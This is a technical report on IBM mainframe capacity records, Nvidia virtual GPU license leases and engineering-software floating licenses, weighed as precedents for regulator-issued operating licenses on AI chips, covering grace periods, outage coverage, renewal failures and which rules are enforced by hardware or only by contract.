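A permanent record raises the machine's capacity permanently. A temporary record limits which types of processor the customer can turn on, how much capacity they can add and how many times they can do so, according to IBM's explanation for an earlier mainframe, the z10. A z17 can hold up to eight temporary records at once.

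The error messages in IBM's guide show that the machine rejects a record if the data is corrupted, if IBM made it for another machine, or if the customer has already used it. Petrie's AI chip would make similar checks and also verify the regulator's signature. IBM does not describe how a mainframe confirms that a record is genuine, so its guide does not show how hard it would be to forge one.

IBM ties these permissions to a whole machine, which its contracts identify by type and serial number. This makes repairs simpler than they were under Intel On Demand, where a replacement processor needed a new license. IBM notes that technicians could repair one earlier mainframe without affecting its active temporary capacity. Licensing whole AI servers would also simplify repairs, but a chip removed from a licensed server would need its own lock.

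### Four kinds of temporary capacity

IBM offers temporary capacity on the z17 under several sets of terms.

| Offering | Purpose | Duration | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/Off Capacity on Demand | Handling short peaks in work | Up to 180 days from the order, extendable | By the day, afterwards or in advance |
| Capacity Backup | Replacing capacity lost in an emergency | 10 days for a test, 90 for a real emergency, under a contract of one to five years | One fee per record, in advance |
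| Flexible Capacity | Moving capacity between sites | Up to 12 months per move | Uses capacity the customer already owns |
| Tailored Fit Pricing | Keeping extra capacity on all the time | Extendable to five years | By actual use |

An On/Off record can at most double the capacity the customer has bought. IBM measures this limit in processing capacity, not number of processors, so a machine with 11 full-speed processors can go up to 26.

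Customers can pay for On/Off capacity in advance by buying tokens. In an example from an IBM (2012) conference presentation on earlier mainframes, a customer who wants 200 extra MSUs for 60 days buys 12,000 tokens. Running 47 extra MSUs for five days uses 235 tokens and leaves 11,765. The machine switches the extra capacity off when the tokens run out. Like Petrie's count of clock cycles, this meter measures how long capacity is switched on more than how much work it does.

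Capacity Backup gives the customer one free test for each year of the contract, but only one real activation. That activation can last up to 90 days, probably because recovery can take that long. IBM wrote of the z10 that disasters could take up to three months to remedy. The customer's staff or software declares whether an activation is a test or real, using a field in IBM's command for turning on capacity. The machine can count the days but cannot detect whether a disaster has happened. Using the real activation also blocks any remaining tests until the customer orders another real activation, which discourages false alarms.

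An AI chip could carry a similar emergency allowance. Its owner could use it once if a renewal failed, and would then have to account for that use. Like a grace period, the allowance would also delay the effect of a refusal to renew.

IBM also offers pay-per-use capacity on its smaller Power servers. Prickett Morgan (2025) reported in *Sundry IBM i And Power Stack Announcements For Your Consideration* that customers would be able to combine it with capacity in IBM's cloud.

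### One On/Off record from order to renewal

The usual procedure for a pay-afterwards record on a connected machine, in IBM's account, runs as follows.

1. The customer signs the contracts, and IBM sets up a web page for ordering upgrades to that machine. The customer can give different employees the right to order, approve and view records.
2. An employee orders a record. IBM recommends choosing the largest permitted upgrade, because ordering and installing the record cost nothing. IBM emails the customer when the record is ready.
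3. An administrator downloads the record to the mainframe's control computer and installs it. The extra processors are still off, and the record can wait there until the customer needs them.
4. Staff turn on any amount of capacity up to the record's limit. They can also schedule this in advance or let software do it when the workload meets conditions they have set.
5. The machine notes the activation in the configuration data it sends to IBM. IBM charges for each 24-hour period and bills the customer the following month for hardware, software and maintenance.
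6. Staff turn the capacity off when the peak has passed. The record stays installed and they can use it again until it expires.

To keep the record beyond 180 days, the customer can repeatedly order replenishment records, which extend the original without switching anything off. A replenishment record can raise the original's limits but cannot lower them. A regulator might want to renew a license at a lower level, which would require a format that allows reductions.

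IBM renews On/Off records automatically on connected machines unless the customer opts out. When a record has 90 days left, IBM generates a replenishment record that expires 180 days later, so the license period L is 180 days and the renewal interval r is 90 days. A connection failure shorter than 90 days should cause no problems, provided the renewal goes through once the connection returns. However, if IBM refused to renew a record, the customer could keep the capacity for up to 180 days. The license in Petrie's 2024 example would last less than eight days of continuous use. IBM can issue long licenses because it bills for whatever the customer uses in the meantime.

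IBM added automatic renewal later. In 2012, it listed this as a feature of its z196 and z114 mainframes that the older z10 lacked.

### Renewal by USB drive

Some mainframes cannot connect to IBM, either because the owner's policy forbids outside connections or because the machine is not under an IBM maintenance agreement. For these machines, IBM sells a separate feature that lets customers carry On/Off records to the machine on removable media. IBM's instructions, last updated in April 2024, cover machines up to the z16, and the newer z17 can also load records from a USB drive.

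The customer signs an additional contract for each machine. IBM does not accept orders until it has the machine's configuration data, which the customer may have to send. An employee then uses a computer with internet access to order and download a record, copies it to a USB drive and takes it to the mainframe's console.

The employee has 24 hours from clicking the download button to install the record. If the drive is lost or damaged, the employee can download the record again, but the original deadline still applies. After installing it, the customer must confirm by sending back the machine's configuration data and billing history. If the customer does not confirm, IBM may charge for the download.

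IBM tells customers not to store records for future use. An employee who no longer wants a downloaded record has to install it on the mainframe and then remove it, rather than delete it from the drive, so that the machine's data can account for it. Petrie had the same concern about unused AI chip licenses.

The customer also has to send IBM the configuration data and billing history every month, even if the extra capacity stayed off. The customer copies each file to a USB drive at the console, then uploads it from an online computer. IBM calculates the monthly bill from these files. The capacity record does not renew automatically, so the customer has to order a replenishment record before the current one expires.

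Under these rules, a disconnected mainframe needs only two or three new records a year but has to return 24 files, so most of the routine work is reporting. A site with 10,000 AI chips would return 240,000 files a year if each chip reported separately on the same schedule, so a regulator would need a way to combine reports. Shorter licenses would also increase the number of new records needed.

IBM's 24-hour window is a contract term, and the only consequence IBM mentions for missing it is a possible charge. Petrie's 2025 design would instead prevent stockpiling by technical means.

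### What happens when a record expires in use

The z17 displays daily warnings starting five days before a temporary record expires. The deadline is midnight Greenwich Mean Time, wherever the machine is. A Capacity Backup record then has a two-day grace period. IBM gave the grace period for On/Off records as one hour in 2012, but the z17 guide does not specify its length.

During the grace period, the customer can turn off everything the record turned on, but cannot make partial changes. When the period ends, the machine removes the temporary processors automatically, and the workload continues on the remaining ones, possibly more slowly. IBM advises customers to take processors out of use in an orderly way beforehand, because performance can suffer if the software is still configured for more processors than the machine has.

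The machine cannot always remove the processors. A z17 will not complete the removal if doing so would leave no processors in the pool that several workloads share. According to IBM's 2012 description of Capacity Backup, a machine that could not remove one of the processors left all of the record's capacity on and checked again every 24 hours.

IBM was stricter with the z9, an older mainframe. According to a comparison in the same presentation, a z9 lost capacity when a customer exceeded the terms of Capacity Backup. The models that followed removed the temporary capacity "if possible".

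This leniency suits a vendor but would work less well for an AI chip regulator. An owner denied a license would have a reason to keep the machine in a state where shutting it down looked unsafe. Any such exception would need a fixed time limit, after which the chip would stop regardless.

### A cap on capacity across two sites

Flexible Capacity lets a customer move work to another site without buying full capacity at both. In IBM's example, a company has three mainframes in Albany for its everyday work and three in Buffalo as a reserve. The Albany machines are 710s with a combined 6,759 MSUs, and the Buffalo machines are 701s with a combined 834, so the company owns 7,593 MSUs in total.

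IBM sets the permanent capacity of all six machines to the 701 level and gives each a Flexible Capacity record that can raise it to a 710. The company normally activates only the records in Albany. If a hurricane threatens, it activates the Buffalo records, moves the work there and deactivates the Albany records.

| | Active in Albany (MSUs) | Active in Buffalo (MSUs) | Total (MSUs) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
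| Before the move | 6,759 | 834 | 7,593 |
| During the move, for up to 24 hours | 6,759 | 6,759 | 13,518 |
| After the move | 834 | 6,759 | 7,593 |

The company can make six complete moves a year and leave its work in Buffalo for up to 12 months. A government or an international agreement could use a similar arrangement to limit the total AI computing power in use while letting owners choose where to run it.

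However, IBM does not describe any way for the machines to check one another. Each can reach full capacity using its own record, and IBM monitors compliance through the data the machines report. A connected machine sends its new configuration within 24 hours of a change. The owner of a disconnected machine uploads the data once a month, so IBM might not learn of a breach for about six weeks. Enforcing the cap directly would require the Buffalo machines to stop running unless they received proof that the Albany machines had reduced their capacity.

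IBM also prohibits moves between countries. This is the rule that would matter most for export controls, but IBM does not mention any way for the machine to check its location.

### Which rules the machine enforces

In 2012 IBM sorted the limits on its temporary capacity records into three groups, which were limits it applies when taking the order, limits the machine enforces, and limits that depend on the contract. The main rules fit these groups fairly well.

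| Rule | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|
| On/Off capacity can at most double purchased capacity | Ordering system |
| A record works only on its own machine and cannot be reused | Machine |
| Temporary capacity ends on the expiry date or when tokens run out | Machine, if it can remove the processors |
| Capacity Backup lasts 10 days for a test and 90 for an emergency | Machine, if it can remove the processors |
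| Capacity Backup may only replace lost capacity | Contract |
| Total capacity must not rise after a move between sites | Contract, with monitoring |
| Capacity may not move to another country | Contract |
| Disconnected customers install records within 24 hours and report monthly | Contract |

The mainframe enforces rules that it can check using a date, a count or its own identity. IBM relies on the contract to enforce rules about the customer's purpose, the machine's location or events elsewhere. An AI chip would have the same limits unless it had a trustworthy source of outside information.

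IBM restricts some processors to particular kinds of work. Its *Authorized Use Table for Machines* (2023) permits one type to run Linux and programs under it, and another to handle up to 70% of certain Python processing. It also allows temporary boosts of up to 60 minutes while a system starts and 30 minutes while it shuts down, and IBM limits these boosts through technical measures. A regulator might want to license an AI chip in the same way, for running models but not for training them. IBM has an advantage because it supplies the mainframe's main operating system and virtualization software, whereas the owners of AI chips choose much of the software that runs on them.

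IBM's contracts also require customers to delete a mainframe's temporary records before selling it. Prickett Morgan (2013) reported in *IBM Locks Down Licensed Internal Code On Power, Mainframe Systems* that IBM was going to require signed acceptance of its license for the machines' internal code. IT Jungle (2014) reported that by the following year, using certain machines was enough to accept the terms. Either form of acceptance gives IBM a legal claim but would do little to stop a smuggler.

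A client agreement reproduced by Law Insider provides for additional charges if a customer uses more than it has licensed. IBM warned in its terms for an older line of midrange servers that software updates might disable programs that circumvented limits on purchased capacity. None of these documents reports that anyone defeated the expiry of a mainframe capacity record.

### What the evidence says about reliability

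IBM's documentation lists many ways an upgrade can fail. The mainframe may be unable to reach IBM, or the data it receives may be corrupted. In one case, a fault in the control computer causes a successful upgrade to disappear at the next restart. The usual remedy is to try again or contact IBM. The documentation covers the failures IBM's engineers prepared for but does not give failure rates.

The customer's records and IBM's also have to agree. After a customer orders a permanent upgrade, IBM's website will not accept another order until the machine's data shows that the first upgrade is installed. If a customer has ordered upgrades both online and through a salesperson, installing them in the wrong sequence can invalidate the earlier ones. A regulator that issued licenses through several offices would risk similar conflicts.

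Licenses from other companies can also prevent software from using added capacity. Software AG, which sells mainframe software, issues license files that contain the machine's serial number and capacity in MSUs. IBM warns that some third-party software may need new keys before it can use additional capacity. A company could therefore activate its backup processors in an emergency and find that an important program cannot use them without a new key.

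Tests are meant to catch such problems in advance. IBM offers one free 24-hour test of On/Off capacity per machine, plus an option with no time limit that goes through the procedure without turning on any processors. An AI chip license scheme could allow the same kind of test, including for sites that load their licenses by hand.

Extra safeguards can slow the response to an emergency. On the z17, customers can require a second employee to approve each capacity change. This protects against mistakes and misuse, but IBM notes that it delays automated requests and suggests that customers might exempt the machines in their disaster recovery centers.

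### Why customers accept it

The evidence on customer acceptance comes mostly from IBM's own descriptions rather than customer surveys. The 180-day, 90-day and 10-day limits were the same in 2025 as in 2012, so customers have at least tolerated them for 13 years. Their tolerance is weaker evidence of acceptance than it would be in a more competitive market, because organizations whose software runs only on IBM mainframes cannot easily switch.

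In return for accepting these terms, customers get cheaper capacity for peaks and emergency capacity that does not increase their IBM software charges. Flexible Capacity also helps companies satisfy regulators who want proof that they can keep operating from another site, so these companies accept IBM's lock partly to comply with regulation.

IBM can revise the permitted uses of built-in capacity at any time, but new restrictions apply only to rights that a customer acquires afterwards. An AI chip regulator could make the same promise about routine conditions, but it could not then tighten those conditions on existing licenses in response to a new danger.

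Permanent capacity never lapses. If everything a customer has bought is permanently active, losing an On/Off record can remove at most half of the machine's capacity, all of it rented. When IBM withdraws a mainframe from sale, the right to use postpaid On/Off records typically ends, but the permanent capacity remains.

Flexible Capacity comes closer to an AI chip operating license, because it makes capacity that the customer owns depend on a temporary record. If none of the records in Albany worked, the three machines there would fall from 6,759 MSUs to 834, or about 12% of their purchased capacity. Without a valid license, Petrie's chip would stop completely, and the scheme Ansari attributes to RAND would leave 1%.

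## Leased licenses and throttled GPUs: Nvidia virtual GPU software

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells virtual GPU software whose licenses normally last one day, whereas IBM's temporary capacity records last for months. A GPU running the software without a license slows down in stages. Nvidia's scheme is the closest commercial precedent for a short operating license on the kind of hardware a regulator would want to control. It is a weaker precedent for security, because the license check happens in the driver (the software an operating system uses to control the GPU) rather than in the chip.

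### What the license covers

A data center can run several virtual machines on one physical computer, each with its own operating system. Nvidia's software lets those machines share a GPU by giving each a virtual GPU with a fixed amount of memory. It can also assign a whole GPU to a single virtual machine, which is called pass-through. Companies use the software mainly to give employees desktops that run in a data center.

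Nvidia describes the current release as having separate licenses for individual applications, ordinary business desktops and professional graphics workstations. Earlier releases had a fourth license for virtual servers doing AI and other heavy computing. Nvidia no longer lists that license with the other three, but its AI software suite, Nvidia AI Enterprise, uses the same license system.

None of these is a license to operate the GPU itself. The AI license applied to work in virtual machines, and Nvidia did not list work run directly on the server's hardware among the license's covered uses. The older K1 and K2 boards could run virtual GPUs without a license, while the Tesla M60 and M6 needed one.

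### From boot to return

Most customers use floating licenses, an arrangement that engineering software companies adopted long before Nvidia. The usual sequence has five steps.

1. The customer buys an entitlement, and an administrator uses Nvidia's licensing website to allocate its licenses to a license server.
2. The administrator copies a configuration file to each virtual machine. The machine uses this file to find its server. The file is valid for 12 years by default.
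3. When the virtual machine boots, it asks the server for a license. If the pool has a free license of the right type, the server lends it for one day.
4. The machine tries to renew once 15% of the lease has passed, or about every three and a half hours.
5. When the machine shuts down, it returns the license to the pool. Administrators can also choose to have machines borrow a license when a user logs in and return it when the user logs out.

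A customer can use a license server that Nvidia hosts in the cloud. Nvidia then does all the maintenance and notes that customers cannot restart the service themselves. A customer can instead run the server in its own data center and load the licenses by hand.

A machine that cannot reach a license server can use a node-locked license, a file that the administrator installs on it. Nvidia introduced this option in release 15.0 of its virtual GPU software. At first, customers had to set up a license server to generate the file, even if the machine would never contact it. Nvidia recently removed that requirement in version 4.0.0 of its license system (release notes last updated October 2026).

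### How much outage a one-day lease covers

With a 24-hour lease and a renewal attempt every 3.6 hours, a running machine can keep its license for at least 20.4 hours (24 − 3.6) after an outage begins. If the cloud service refused to renew, the machine could keep its license for up to 24 hours.

The administrator can set the lease anywhere from 10 minutes to seven days, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16. If machines always renew after 15% of the lease, outage protection lasts for the remaining 85%.

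| Lease | Time between renewals | Outage covered | Longest use after a refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes (minimum) | 1.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 day (default) | 3.6 hours | 20.4 hours | 1 day |
| 7 days (maximum) | 25.2 hours | Almost 6 days | 7 days |

These figures assume that the machine renews soon after the connection returns. In Nvidia's published example log, a machine that could not reach its server at boot recorded a failed attempt every 12 to 18 seconds and got a license 71 seconds after the first failure. Another machine, whose server was working but had no free licenses, tried about every 100 seconds.

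The figures also hold only if the machine stays on. A machine returns its license when it shuts down and has to reach the server when it next boots, so one that restarts during an outage can rely only on the grace period. A power cut that took down a whole data center, including its license server, would put every machine in that position. Petrie's 2025 chip design is also vulnerable to power loss, which resets its allowance to zero, and it has no grace period.

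Nvidia's default lease used to be seven days, but the desktops managed by an administrator who blogs as terenceluk (2021) had one-day leases. The administrator wanted the desktops to take out new licenses, but decided against shortening the leases further in case the license server ever failed. Instead, the administrator deleted the existing licenses from the server's records, which an Nvidia support engineer had said would not disturb desktops in use. Deleting a license from the server therefore does not withdraw it from the machine using it, and a regulator's database would have the same limitation.

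### A daily lease from a server with a three-year file

The one-day lease limits how long a machine can run without its license server, but if the customer owns that server, the lease does little to stop them from operating without Nvidia.

Since version 3.4 of the license system, the file that an administrator loads onto an on-premises server has been valid for three years from the date of download. Nvidia describes this as a security improvement. Because the server has no connection to Nvidia, it could keep issuing daily leases until the file or the customer's entitlement expired. A customer with a new file and a long entitlement could therefore keep renewing its leases for about three years after Nvidia decided to cut it off. With the cloud service, Nvidia could cut the customer off within a day.

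An AI company might reasonably ask to run its own license server so that its chips would not depend on a regulator's network. The regulator would then have to limit how long the server could issue licenses, as well as how long each chip's license lasted. If the file authorizing the server lasted 30 days and each chip's license lasted one day, a company that was refused renewal could keep running its chips for up to 31 days.

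If an administrator restores an earlier copy of the on-premises server after a failed upgrade, the server stops producing configuration files for new machines until the administrator downloads a reset file from Nvidia's website. Nvidia does not explain why, but the check probably guards against duplicated licenses. Petrie's chip guards against them by permanently recording the number of each license it has used.

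### What an unlicensed GPU can still do

A virtual machine's GPU works at full capability when the machine boots, even without a license. The restrictions on an unlicensed machine depend on how long ago it booted and loaded its driver. In release 16, they affect both graphics and CUDA, the Nvidia platform that lets programs use a GPU for general calculations, including AI.

| Time since boot without a license | Graphics | CUDA |
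|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full capability | Full capability |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second | Slower, by an amount Nvidia does not specify |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stops working |

After 24 hours the software also limits how much of the GPU's resources a virtual GPU can use, so some applications fail to start or display correctly. Nvidia's guide to the current release lists the same two time limits but no frame rates.

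These restrictions affect AI developers more severely than desktop users. A designer would struggle to work at 3 frames per second but could probably still save a file, whereas a program training an AI model through CUDA could not continue. For AI work, Nvidia's scheme therefore slows the program and then stops it completely, like Petrie's chip but with a day's delay.

Nvidia measures both limits from when the machine boots, and it refers customers who ask about lost connections to the same rules. If these rules are taken literally, a machine that had been running for more than a day would get no new grace period when its lease ran out and would go straight to the strictest limits. The grace period is most useful for machines that cannot get a license when they start. An AI chip with a similar allowance would need to record how much of the allowance the owner had used, as IBM's mainframes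 do with emergency activations.

Full capability returns when the machine gets a license, although the user may have to restart applications opened while it was unlicensed. Intel On Demand needed a cold reboot to finish activating a feature, but Nvidia's software can slow a GPU and restore it while the machine keeps running. This matters if a license has to be renewed hundreds of times.

### Stricter and looser rules on the same boards

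Nvidia has changed these rules at least three times. In the August edition of Nvidia's *GRID Licensing* (2016), which used the product's earlier name, an unlicensed virtual GPU was limited from boot to 3 frames per second and a maximum resolution of 1280 × 1024. In the November edition of Nvidia's *GRID Licensing* (2016), which covered version 4.1, an unlicensed virtual GPU ran at full capability indefinitely, and the only consequence was that Windows users received repeated warnings.

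In release 9, Nvidia went back to limiting unlicensed virtual GPUs to 3 frames per second from boot, and also disabled CUDA. An AI server that could not reach its license server at startup would have been useless for AI work until it connected. Release 11 introduced the current sequence of full capability at boot, followed by restrictions after 20 minutes and after 24 hours.

Nvidia gives no reason for these changes in its guides. Under the current sequence, an administrator has 20 minutes to fix a fault before users notice anything, and a day before AI programs stop. A customer without a license also gets a day of partial use. A vendor loses little from that, but a day of unlicensed use on thousands of AI chips could matter to a regulator.

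### Uses that only the contract covers

The software checks only some of the licenses that customers need. In the current release, the contract requires a license to run ordinary PC applications on a whole GPU, either through pass-through or without virtualization, but the machine never requests one. Nvidia's status tool still reports the product as licensed. A regulator could not tell from such a report whether the owner had permission.

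Nvidia also requires a license for each concurrent user of a shared application server, but the software enforces only one license per server. If 50 people use the server at once, only the contract requires the other 49 licenses.

The rules for AI servers had a similar gap. In releases 9 and 11, a customer that assigned several whole GPUs to one virtual machine for AI work needed a license for each GPU, but the software again enforced only one. A virtual machine with eight GPUs could therefore run with one license, and Nvidia had to enforce the other seven through its contract. Large AI systems use many GPUs together, so a license system that counted machines instead of chips would miss most of their capacity.

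### Clocks, lost licenses and failed renewals

Nvidia's support documents describe licensing faults but do not give failure rates. Many of these faults would affect customers who had paid for enough licenses.

A server does not lease a license to a machine if their clocks differ by more than 10 minutes. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026), this is "Not a bug", because the limit is meant to prevent problems from clocks that someone has turned back. But a common cause of the failure is a machine or server that has not adjusted for daylight saving time. Petrie's 2024 design avoids this problem by counting clock cycles instead of reading the date.

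Floating licenses can also get stuck. A virtual machine that loses power suddenly may not return its license, and the server then keeps it reserved until the lease runs out. Nvidia's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off* (2025) gives the delay as seven days, which matches the older default lease, and warns that automated test systems can use up their whole pool this way. If k machines a day disappear without returning their licenses, and each lease has L days left when its machine disappears, the number of stuck licenses settles at

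k × L.

With 20 such machines a day, a seven-day lease ties up 140 licenses and a one-day lease ties up 20. Nvidia therefore recommends a shorter lease, which recovers lost licenses sooner but covers only shorter outages. Node-locked AI chip licenses would avoid the problem of lost licenses, but it could return if a regulator limited how many chips an owner could run at once and let the owner choose which ones.

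The server can also lend two licenses to one virtual machine. It normally identifies a machine by the address of its network connection, so this can happen when a machine loses power and comes back with different network settings. Nvidia lets administrators set the identifier in advance to prevent this. A physical chip with a permanent device ID would be easier to track.

Some failures occur when one entitlement ends and the next begins. Nvidia warns in *Licensing Issues* that a machine that takes out a lease on the last day of an entitlement may be unable to renew the lease, although leases taken out earlier carry over to the customer's next entitlement. Nvidia advises getting the lease at least a day before the entitlement ends, which is difficult for a machine that starts on the last day. An AI chip regulator could reduce this risk by letting consecutive approvals overlap.

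Customers have reported license renewals that failed without an obvious cause. One customer restarted all 55 of its virtual machines over a weekend and confirmed that the server had issued 55 licenses. When staff returned, the server showed only 12 in use, although the customer owned 70. Restarting a machine restored its license, but users had already noticed slow performance. The report does not establish whether the machines, the network or the server was at fault. The failure occurred even though the customer had spare licenses and two working license servers.

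Monitoring can also fail. A fault that Nvidia fixed in version 4.0.0 could stop the license server from sending the email alerts that administrators had set up for failed leases.

### Backup servers and compulsory upgrades

A customer can group several on-premises license servers as backups for one another. Nvidia originally allowed two per group and raised the limit to nine with release 16.1 of the virtual GPU software. One server issues licenses and continually updates the others' records of which machines hold them. If it fails, the backup that has been running longest takes over.

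A backup server takes over when the main one stops responding, its database fails, it runs short of memory or disk space, or too many license requests fail. Counting failed requests is sensible because a server can appear healthy but be unable to issue licenses. In a group of two, the remaining server has no backup until the administrator repairs the other one.

Extra servers protect against the failure of one machine, but much less against a software fault they all share. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU License Server Release Notes* describes a fault in the 2019.05 version of an earlier license server that prevented virtual machines from obtaining or renewing licenses. A regulator that planned for nine servers would still need a way to roll all of them back to an older version, and licenses that lasted until the rollback was finished.

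Upgrades have also caused failures. Nvidia ended support for that earlier license server on July 31, 2023, so customers had to move to the new system. Nvidia then dropped support for on-premises servers older than version 3.4 in release 18 of the virtual GPU software. If an administrator upgrades the virtual machines before the license server, the machines cannot get licenses. The administrator also has to download a new server file, which starts the three-year limit. Customers of the cloud service did not have to do anything because Nvidia had already upgraded it.

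Under one of Nvidia's upgrade methods, a license server without a backup stops issuing licenses until the upgrade is finished. A delay of a few hours would not affect machines with most of a one-day lease left, but a machine that booted during the upgrade would start to slow down after 20 minutes. Nvidia also lists a case in which licensing stopped working on a Linux machine after an administrator upgraded its GPU driver.

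AI chips may stay in use for five years or more, so their license system would probably go through several such upgrades. The regulator would have to either keep supporting old chips that owners could not or would not update, or accept that some chips with approved owners would stop working.

### A lock in the driver

Unofficial substitutes for Nvidia's license server exist, whereas press coverage and Intel's documents contain no sign that anyone defeated the activation check for Intel On Demand. It is unclear how many people use the Nvidia substitutes, and large companies that need Nvidia's technical support have good reasons to avoid them.

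The difference is consistent with where each company put the check. An Intel processor checks the license internally, and the Linux driver only delivers the file. Nvidia's check runs in software on a virtual machine that the customer administers, and the license server may also be in the customer's building. The 2016 guides support this reading, because the same Tesla M60 board was severely limited under one version of the software and not limited at all under another.

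This makes Nvidia's experience a poor guide to how well a lock inside an AI chip would hold. Petrie's 2024 firmware accepts only licenses signed by the regulator, so an unofficial server without the regulator's private key could not create valid ones. An owner would have to attack the firmware or the chip, which is harder than changing software on a computer the owner already controls. But a scheme that relied on an ordinary driver, perhaps because it would be faster to introduce, would have a weakness that people have already exploited to avoid license fees.

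Putting the rules in software lets the vendor change them without designing a new GPU. Nvidia could replace an immediate restriction with a gradual one this way, and a regulator might also want to correct a grace period that proved too short or too long. However, new rules take effect only on machines that install the new version. A regulator that issued stricter firmware would need chips that could not be rolled back to the old version, and licenses that worked only with the new one.

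## Floating licenses, dongles and borrowing in engineering software

Programs for chip design, simulation and computer-aided design (CAD) also use floating licenses. They usually stay in contact with a license server while they run, so their vendors had to decide what happens when the server fails or an engineer takes a laptop home. Some vendors also put the license in a dongle, a small piece of hardware that plugs into the computer.

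### Checking a license out and back in

Chip-design software maker Synopsys and other vendors build the FlexNet Publisher licensing system into their programs. Flexera's *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* (2023) describes the usual sequence.

1. The customer chooses a computer to act as the license server and sends the vendor its host identifier, a code that distinguishes it from other machines.
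2. The vendor returns a license file, which lists each licensed feature, its expiry date and how many people can use it at once. The vendor's signature covers the host identifier, so the file works only on that server.
3. When an engineer opens the program, it checks out a license, and the server has one fewer to lend.
4. While the program runs, it exchanges short messages called heartbeats with the server to confirm that they are still connected.
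5. When the engineer closes the program, the license returns to the pool. If the pool is empty, the server refuses the next request.

Serving floating licenses takes little computing power. A checkout generally transfers less than 1 KB of data, and a server with few users may need only seconds of processor time over many days.

Vendors can also attach conditions to a license, such as restricting it to computers in certain time zones, which is a crude location check. This check would not have detected the reported diversion of 2,400 AI chips from Malaysia to China, because the two countries share a time zone.

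### How many licenses 100 engineers need

Suppose 100 engineers each use a program 20% of the time. On average 20 of them are using it at once, but 20 licenses would not be enough, because at busy moments 25 or 30 engineers want the program together. The Erlang B formula, which comes from telephone engineering, estimates the share of requests that arrive when every license is taken:

B = (Aⁿ / n!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aⁿ/n!)

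Here n is the number of licenses and A, which is 20 in this case, is the average number of people who would be using the program if the pool never ran out.

| Licenses | Requests refused |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 15.9% |
| 25 | 5.0% |
| 28 | 1.9% |
| 30 | 0.8% |

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that an engineer who gets no license does something else. If everyone opens the program after the same meeting, the server will refuse more requests than the formula predicts.

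Large pools need fewer licenses per user than small ones. If the same engineers worked in ten teams with separate pools, each team would need 5 licenses to keep refusals just under 4%, or 50 in total. A single shared pool would do as well with 26. An AI company that keeps its chips busy almost all the time would save much less by pooling, so it would lose little if a regulator tied each license to one chip.

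FlexNet also lets a vendor allow an overdraft, a number of licenses beyond those the customer has bought. In the example, an overdraft of five on a pool of 25 would cut refusals from 5% to 0.8%. Reporting software records the excess, which the vendor can take as a sign that the customer should buy more. A regulator that capped an owner's computing power could not allow an overdraft without raising the cap.

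### Two servers out of three

A customer can protect itself against a failed license server by running three servers. One issues the licenses, and another takes over if it fails. At least two must be working and in contact with each other, according to *Overview of Three-Server Redundancy* from Revenera, the Flexera brand that sells FlexNet.

The majority requirement is meant to prevent cheating. Revenera's *Three Server Requirement for a Redundant Server Configuration* describes dishonest users who cut the servers off from each other but keep them connected to the engineers' computers. If a server could issue licenses without reaching the others, each of the three would lend out the full pool. Under the majority rule, only a group of at least two connected servers can issue licenses, and three servers can form only one such group at a time.

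If each server works 99% of the time and they fail independently, a customer with one server has no licenses for about 88 hours a year. With three servers, at least two are working for all but about 3 hours a year. Two servers that both had to work would be down for about 174 hours a year, longer than a single server.

In practice, server failures are not always independent. Revenera's *Redundant Server Failures* recommends controlling the load from users' computers, because too much load can cause the servers to lose their majority.

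A regulator might not need the majority rule, which exists to stop two servers from lending the same floating license. In Petrie's 2025 design, each license is tied to a random number generated by one chip, so no other chip could use it. Any working server could therefore issue the license, even if it had lost contact with the other servers.

### What engineers lose when the server is down

Engineering programs can generally run without a license server for much less time than Nvidia's one-day lease allows. The simulation program Ansys Mechanical exits after a 60-minute countdown, according to Ansys' *The License Manager Server Is Down*. MATLAB, a numerical computing program, sends a heartbeat to the license server every ten minutes. If the connection is lost, it usually shows warnings for 20 minutes, then stays open but stops working, according to MathWorks' *What happens to my MATLAB session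 if I suddenly lose my connection* (2010). Some disconnections make it freeze sooner, and users can lose unsaved work.

Maya, Autodesk's animation program, has a more lenient policy. If it loses its connection to the license server, it tries to reconnect for 120 minutes and then gives the user another ten minutes to save, according to Autodesk's *Losing connection to the license server*.

When Lumerical, an optical design program, loses contact with its license server, the design window keeps working for 60 minutes and then becomes read-only, according to its maker, Ansys. A running simulation stops with an error after several failed attempts to reach the server. An AI training run is more like the simulation, since it may continue unattended for weeks, so an AI chip would need to give its software time to save its progress before the license ran out.

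When a computer loses contact with the Lumerical license server, the server waits two to three hours before returning the computer's license to the pool. By then the design window on that computer has been locked for at least an hour, so two engineers can't use the same license at once. Any scheme that lets a license move between machines should likewise lock the old machine before the server reissues the license.

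The support pages do not give failure rates or costs. At the example company, where 20 engineers use the program on average, a four-hour outage that stops the program after a 60-minute countdown would lose about 60 hours of use, not counting any lost work.

### Borrowing a license for a trip

An engineer who will be away from the network can borrow a license. Revenera's *License Borrowing with BORROW* explains that the engineer sets a return date and opens the program while still connected. The laptop stores a record that lets the program run offline until that date, and the server withholds the license from other users. When the period ends, the record expires and the server can lend the license to someone else. Rockwell Automation's *Requirements and restrictions for borrowed activations* notes that, with the company's industrial software, neither machine has to contact the other at that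 point.

FlexNet's default borrowing period is one week. MathWorks lets MATLAB users choose from 1 to 30 days. SolidWorks, a CAD program, normally allows up to 30 days. Its *Borrowing and Returning SolidNetWork Licenses* says administrators can decide who may borrow licenses and can hold some back for the office.

Once an engineer borrows a FlexNet license onto a laptop, the server cannot take it back. Revenera's *Returning Borrowed License Early at the Server Side* says that the engineer has to reconnect the same laptop and return the license from there, and some vendors do not allow early returns at all. If someone steals the laptop, the company is one license short until the borrowing period ends. The software also keeps working until then if the company dismisses the engineer.

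An engineer cannot renew a borrowed license before it expires, according to Revenera's *Borrowing a License*. An engineer whose flight home is canceled on the license's last day therefore loses access to the program. This makes borrowing a poor model for AI chips, because without early renewal, an outage at expiry could leave a chip without a valid license.

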